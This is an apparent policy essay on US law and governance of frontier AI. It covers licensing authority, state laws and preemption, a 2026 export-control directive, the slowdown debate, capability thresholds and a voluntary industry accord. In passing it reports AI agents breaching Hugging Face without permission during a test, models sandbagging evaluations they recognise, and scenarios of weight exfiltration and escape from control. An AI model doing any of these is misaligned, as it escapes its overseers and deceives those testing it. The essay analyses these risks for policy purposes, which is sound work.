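An agency needs especially clear authority for a decision of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied this "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it held that the Clean Air Act didn't let the Environmental Protection Agency move the country's electricity production from coal to cleaner sources. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would cover AI licensing, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that no existing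 agency has the power to license frontier models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, can write technical standards but can't punish a company for ignoring them.

A president might try to restrict AI development under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies needed for national defence. The Biden administration relied on it for part of a 2023 executive order on AI, which was repealed without a court challenge. Mark and Scher think basing a licensing system on the Act would be risky, because the Act is meant to increase the supply of critical goods, while licensing AI would restrict supply. The Act's power to collect information better supports requiring reports on large training runs than banning them.

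Even with a new statute, an agency would be slow to issue a rule. Mark and Scher calculate that White House review of a major rule can take up to 90 days, public comment usually another 30 to 60, and a second review up to 90 more. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule, and developers now release new models every few weeks or months. Congress could waive some of these steps, and agencies can skip public comment for good cause, such as an emergency. The agency would still need evidence and a consistent explanation for its rule, and it would have to prove the level of risk its statute requires, as in the *Benzene* case.

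### State laws and the commerce clause

A state can pass laws to protect its residents without permission from Congress, but the Constitution limits its power over business outside its borders. Courts have inferred this limit, known as the dormant commerce clause, from Congress's power over interstate trade. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that Colorado's law was invalid because it applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was based.

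The argument that state AI laws are unconstitutional because of their large effects in other states became much weaker after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The Supreme Court upheld the law and refused to adopt a general rule against state laws with such effects. A state that requires disclosures or tests before a company offers a model to its residents is in a similar position to California.

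A state ban on training is harder to compare with California's restriction on pork sales. If Florida prohibited OpenAI from training a model in a Texas data centre, it would be regulating conduct in another state before any product had reached Florida. In *Ross* the Court distinguished its earlier decision against an Illinois law that directly regulated transactions with no connection to Illinois. California could ban training within its own borders with less legal risk, but that would reduce the danger from AI less, because its companies already use data centres in other states.

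### xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado

The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws without a federal statute that overrides them. On December 11, 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off certain federal broadband funds for any state whose AI laws count as "onerous". Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, but an executive order with no statute behind it cannot, so the order depends on winning lawsuits and on states' need for money.

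The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado on April 24, 2026. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) explains that xAI had raised free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection, while the department argued only equal protection. The department claimed that the law forced developers to discriminate by making them liable for unintended differences between groups, and that it allowed discrimination intended to increase diversity. A state frontier safety law contains nothing similar, so a victory on equal protection would have done little against SB 53, and xAI's other arguments would have mattered much more.

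No court ruled on any of them. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved both sides' request to delay enforcement, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notices to consumers. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The suit may have helped weaken the law, but it did not establish that the original was unconstitutional.

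xAI also sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, again with the Justice Department's support. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), a judge refused to block the ban in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after its enactment to sue. xAI appealed. That ruling provides little guidance on whether a state can restrict a dangerous model.

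Political pressure can be quicker than a lawsuit. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate in a letter that a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without opposition but died in the Senate.

### Whether Congress will override the states

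Congress could settle much of this dispute by passing a preemption law, but had not done so by the start of December 2026. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

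The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its original text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The phrase itself does not make clear whether existing state duties would count as "new." The bill would preserve generally applicable state law, so it would probably still allow public nuisance and unfair competition suits.

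After the Democrats' victory in November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A court might struggle to decide which law is weaker if, for instance, a state law required faster incident reports than the federal law but no audit.

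In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement claiming that federal law already preempts some state AI laws where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement has no legal force of its own, and after *Loper Bright* a judge owes no deference to the FTC's reading of its statute.

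Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a supporter of state regulation who wrote the Utah bill, wants states to keep control of matters such as deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This division is sensible if Congress regulates those risks, but if it preempts state safety laws and puts little in their place, the risks will be largely unregulated.

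### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The strongest federal action so far was a directive that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. Within ninety minutes, the public had lost access worldwide to the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This account comes from a complaint by Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit suing for the rules behind the government's actions. According to the complaint, the bureau relied on an export-control power rather than a statute about AI, and had never before used that power to control access to an AI model.

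Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries and foreign nationals. Anthropic may have cut off everyone because it could not identify its foreign users in ninety minutes, though the complaint doesn't explain this. If the bureau used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its main statute, it avoided many of the delays that Mark and Scher describe. The Act exempts the bureau's decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and from most ordinary judicial review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, as plaintiffs did against export controls in the encryption cases of the 1990s.

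The government soon let a group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. The directive showed what the government can do in practice, but it ended without a ruling on its legality. A court could still ask whether Congress clearly authorised the use of export controls as a licensing system for American AI models.

Protect Democracy does not say what danger the bureau cited, but the government's other actions that summer suggest it was hacking. Ten days before the directive, the president had signed an executive order on AI and security that called for a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities. It also called for a voluntary system under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to powerful new models. The Hugging Face breach, the best evidence of misalignment, had not yet happened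 when the directive was issued.

Restoring access through trusted partners also makes more sense as a response to misuse than to misalignment. Limiting access to organisations such as banks and security companies reduces the danger of misuse because they are less likely than anonymous customers to use a model for crime. It does much less about a model that acts against its user's wishes, although a careful user might notice the problem sooner. Nothing in the complaint's account suggests that Anthropic had to stop training models or using them internally, where a misaligned model could first cause harm.

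The directive is therefore a precedent mainly for restricting access to models that people could misuse. Export law might apply to misalignment in one unusual case, if a model tried to copy its weights to a server abroad. Even then, the government could control only where the weights went, and it would need another power to stop the developer from training a similar model.

Protect Democracy sued in Washington on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, after four agencies failed to produce records it had requested in August. It wants the text of the voluntary review system, the names of the participants, the terms they accepted and the legal authority for the programme. It is not asking the court to declare the directive unlawful. The White House said in August that the system was complete and unclassified but declined to publish it. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret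 rules for AI model release* (2026), the group says it supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects to secret rules for deciding who may release them.

The records could also show whether the government's review covers misalignment at all. The complaint notes that outside evaluators can't tell whether federal officials test for the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach. If officials test only whether a model can hack, they would learn how dangerous it could be if misaligned, but not whether it was likely to attack anyone without instructions.

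## The dispute over restricting development now

AI experts disagree about whether governments should restrict AI development, even where the law allows it. Some want a slowdown now. Others think the fear of catastrophe is a bad reason for restrictions. A third group would first require companies to disclose information, and impose stricter rules only once a model crosses a set level of danger.

### The case for slowing down now

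Proof that an AI system can permanently escape human control might come only from a system that has already done it. New rules also take time to come into force. California's disclosure law took effect 15 months after Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and developers in Illinois won't need an auditor until 18 months after the governor signed that state's law. If Dario Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months, a legislature that waits for the first such attack will act too late.

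In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development because of the Hugging Face breach and because progress has sped up since the summer, as companies use AI to build its successors. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so researchers could have learned little from them. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work now could greatly reduce the risk. He may be right, but nobody has measured how much risk a year of alignment work removes.

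An AI company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and if its rivals slow down, it gains by continuing. Each company therefore has a reason to continue whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as this kind of dilemma. The dilemma is a good argument for a binding rule, because a rule that covers every company removes the advantage of continuing.

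In a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier", 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, supports the letter but points out that it asks for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, so citing the signatures in favour of a halt misuses them.

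The Superintelligence Statement, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, goes much further. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Such a ban might not affect today's chatbots. But the statement is only a sentence long, and it doesn't specify how to test whether a training run is likely to produce superintelligence or who would decide that scientists agreed.

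Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Individual U.S. states could still go further in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

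Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The question is fair, because Amodei's worry about authoritarian states wouldn't apply to such a pause. But neither of the two governments that matter most, the US and China, currently wants to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei also backs restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes, and this has made Chinese cooperation harder to get.

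### The case against restricting on this ground

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who object to extinction probabilities, set out their wider view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to learn how to use it safely. A company will normally try a system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones, and a system that pursued its goals in a dangerously literal way would fail the small jobs. They therefore think a capable model could cause a catastrophe only if somebody also gave it power.

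The July breach is a problem for this argument because OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face without permission, during a test, before any customer had used the main model. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was limited and that better security would have prevented it. That is largely true of this case, but it means relying on AI companies' internal security, which failed, instead of on customers' caution.

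They also think that limiting who may build powerful AI would make society more fragile. If a few licensed companies supply everyone, one flaw can affect everyone at once. They would rather strengthen the defences of whatever an AI system or a criminal might attack. The fragility argument is a good objection to licensing, because licensing would favour large firms that can afford lawyers and inspections. It is much weaker against the existing state laws, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

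Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, has argued for years that courts and existing agencies can already deal with most harms from AI, and that worldwide controls on computing would require intrusive surveillance. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period moratorium", during which governments would hold off on new rules specific to AI. His trust in existing law is reasonable for fraud or a defective product, where a victim can sue and collect, but much less so for a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

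Opponents of restriction also argue that present harms, such as chatbots that encourage suicide, deserve legislators' limited time more than a speculative disaster does. State governments, at least, do not seem preoccupied with disaster. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed all 18 reports that state AI committees had published and found that they emphasised benefits over risks and discussed most risks only briefly. Some measures can also address both present harms and potential disasters. An incident-reporting system, for example, can cover incidents involving suicidal teenagers as well as rogue AI agents, although the current frontier laws mostly cover the latter.

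The White House's main concern is competition. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* summarises its policy as removing regulations and taking account of a state's AI rules when distributing federal money. The administration opposes restrictive laws but has still limited access to some models without one. It cut off two Anthropic models for 18 days in June. Fortune reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of the Anthropic models.

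### Information first

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, recommended in June 2025 that the state rely on disclosure, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It also warned against using computing power alone to decide which developers a rule should cover. A month later, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made a similar case in *Science*, arguing that policy should produce evidence as well as follow it, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting independent researchers who look for flaws. Narayanan, a co-author, doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe but still wants companies to disclose more.

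Supporters can answer the objection that information doesn't stop anything by deciding in advance what a government will do if the information is alarming. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, takes this approach in a roadmap described by Lau and colleagues. The roadmap combines mandatory incident reports with government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. California's report led to mandatory incident reporting in SB 53, but no state has enacted the authority to halt deployment.

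### The quarrel over evidence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's approach. He argued that by singling out the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

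These reasons look weaker at the end of 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so a law that covered only the settings in which customers use AI would not have applied to them. The objection about size still has some merit, but Newsom later signed SB 53, which also uses computing power to decide which models are covered. A crude measure of size does less damage when it triggers a duty to publish rather than a shutdown requirement.

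There is also more data on how AI capabilities have changed over time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In August 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps on average. By April 2026, two models averaged about 22, and each sometimes completed the whole attack.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is valuable but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because familiar harms that are easy to measure produce more evidence than unprecedented ones. AI companies also control much of the evidence and can choose what to study and publish. Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more proof with those of tobacco companies in the 1960s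 and oil companies in the 1980s, which used uncertainty to delay regulation.

Events in 2026 support the point about control. In May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reaching the internet. A legislator who asked in June for evidence of such behaviour would probably have found none, and might have concluded that the fear was groundless.

The comparison with tobacco is less convincing. By the mid-1960s large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies were disputing that evidence. No comparable studies link AI to extinction, so a legislator who asks for better evidence isn't necessarily stalling. The absence of evidence might also mean that the danger is small. A legislature that required no evidence could restrict anything that enough people feared.

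The California Report on Frontier AI Policy takes a middle position. It counts prediction and modelling as evidence, and notes that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous harm. But that prediction rests on well-tested physics, and there is no equally well-tested theory of what a misaligned model would do. The example justifies acting before a disaster when the theory is good, but whether the theory is good enough in the case of AI is still disputed.

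The two sides want many of the same policies. Most of the 15 policy goals that Casper and colleagues propose would help governments find and study risks, for instance by registering models, letting outsiders assess them and requiring incident reports. Bommasani and colleagues would probably accept most of these. The argument about who controls the evidence therefore supports compelling disclosure much more strongly than it supports halting development. It could also support one tougher rule, which would let a regulator treat a safety test as failed if a company could have run it but didn't.

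### How a trigger would work

A trigger links a measurement to a consequence in advance. Legislators who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree on what should happen if a model reaches a certain point. Most large developers already have thresholds of their own, but they define them differently and often rely on private tests. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. Their threshold for hacking would work roughly as follows:

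1. An evaluator runs the model repeatedly on the simulated network attack. The software set-up, the number of attempts and the computing budget (100 million tokens, or small pieces of text) are all fixed beforehand.
2. The model crosses the lowest threshold if the rate at which it completes the whole attack is statistically distinguishable from zero.
3. The developer must then apply stronger safeguards. How strong they need to be depends on who can use the model, since a model that anyone can download is harder to control than one reserved for vetted customers.
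4. An auditor checks whether the safeguards work, for example by measuring how often users get past identity checks or monitoring.

| Model | Date | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks | Crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with a tenth of the computing budget) | 0 of 10 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | Yes |
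| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | Yes |

To estimate how strong the safeguards should be, Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm for each type of attack:

*expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success*

They then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. On their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release gives them to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that a public release would add about $67 billion a year. The $500 billion estimate has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the target would be 7.5% at the low end and 0.75% at the high end.

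The $1 billion benchmark comes from SB 53, but that law applies it to damage from a single incident, while the calculation adds up a year's attacks. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, call their figures illustrative, and say the trigger doesn't depend on them. This is sensible, because it is much easier to agree that a model has completed an attack than on what the attack would cost the world.

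### Where triggers fail

The proposed threshold has a statistical flaw. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to exceed zero, which is meant to stop a single lucky attempt from setting off the trigger. But the lower end of the proposed Clopper–Pearson interval exceeds zero as soon as a model succeeds once, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of setting off the trigger in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

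A model can also stay below the threshold by luck. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate as high as 31%. By the same method, an evaluator would need about 72 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 5%. A stricter rule could require the developer to show that the rate is this low before release, instead of requiring the evaluator to observe a success.

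Models are also more likely to succeed when given more computing power, with no sign yet of a limit, so a model that fails with an evaluator's budget might succeed with a criminal's. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Models now solve about 93% of Cybench, an older hacking test, so it is useless for comparing them.

Misalignment makes tests of a model's abilities even less reliable, because a model that recognises a test could fail it deliberately. Passing a test proves that the model has at least the ability tested, but failing is weak evidence that it lacks that ability if it had a reason to hide it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by studying the model's training and internal workings, but that requires much more access than running a test.

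For some dangers, there isn't enough data to set a threshold. Anterola and colleagues reached this conclusion about biological weapons after applying their method to them. The companies' policies also have gaps. Anthropic put off setting a threshold for hacking, then dropped the category from the version of its safety policy adopted in February 2026.

The proposal has no threshold for misalignment either. Its hacking threshold concerns human criminals who use a model, so a model kept inside the company counts as relatively safe, but the July breach began inside a company. A threshold for misalignment would need a measure such as how often a model attacks other people's systems without instructions, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

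A legislature could partly avoid this problem by requiring containment for any model that can complete the simulated attack in the hacking test. The developer would have to keep the model off the live internet during tests and monitor communications between agents, even if the model seemed well behaved. Such a rule would have covered the kind of danger that appeared in July without requiring anyone to prove what the model's goals were.

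For AI that speeds up AI research, the proposed method is to measure the normal rate of progress and check whether a new model breaks the trend. This could help define the speed limit that Amodei wants. But a break becomes visible only after somebody has built the model that causes it, so the trigger could slow the next model but not that one.

Even a perfect trigger needs someone to enforce it. Anterola and colleagues describe their hacking threshold as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable", because no authority can compel the audits that a threshold shared by all companies would require. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a common standard. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53 that is separate from its main safety policy, and worries that companies could meet any reporting duty with documents that don't guide their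 decisions.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

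The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it "morally binding". The administration presented it as a substitute for regulation. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

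The Accord addresses misalignment directly. The companies promised to ensure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, which is what happened in July. The state definitions of catastrophic risk also cover autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade control, but only where these could contribute to a very large loss, whereas the companies' promise has no such minimum. Under the Accord, the companies are also supposed to have an outside auditor by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois requires one.

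However, no test result obliges a company to delay a model under the Accord, and the companies haven't agreed on a common auditor or testing method. Each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board committee. Illinois, by contrast, bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and can fine a developer that ignores the law. A company that leaves the Accord faces embarrassment, which it might accept if a rival were about to overtake it.

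The promises could still have some legal effect. If a company falsely told customers that it was complying, an attorney general could sue for deception, much as Florida has over OpenAI's pledge to its alignment team. The Accord might also influence what courts consider reasonable care, since a victim could argue that a developer was careless to ignore a precaution its competitors had adopted. But even a developer that kept every promise could be held liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios, although most of the industry didn't supply them, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

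The administration has since added deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and all six companies met on December 3. The companies agreed that by December 31 they would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. These deadlines are an improvement because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to judge the quality of the standards, since they are internal to each company.

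The Super Intelligence Force is the government body responsible for following this up. Trump created it in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). If an auditor reported in January that a company should delay its best model, Clayton would have no power under the Accord to order the delay, and his main task would give him a reason not to ask for one.
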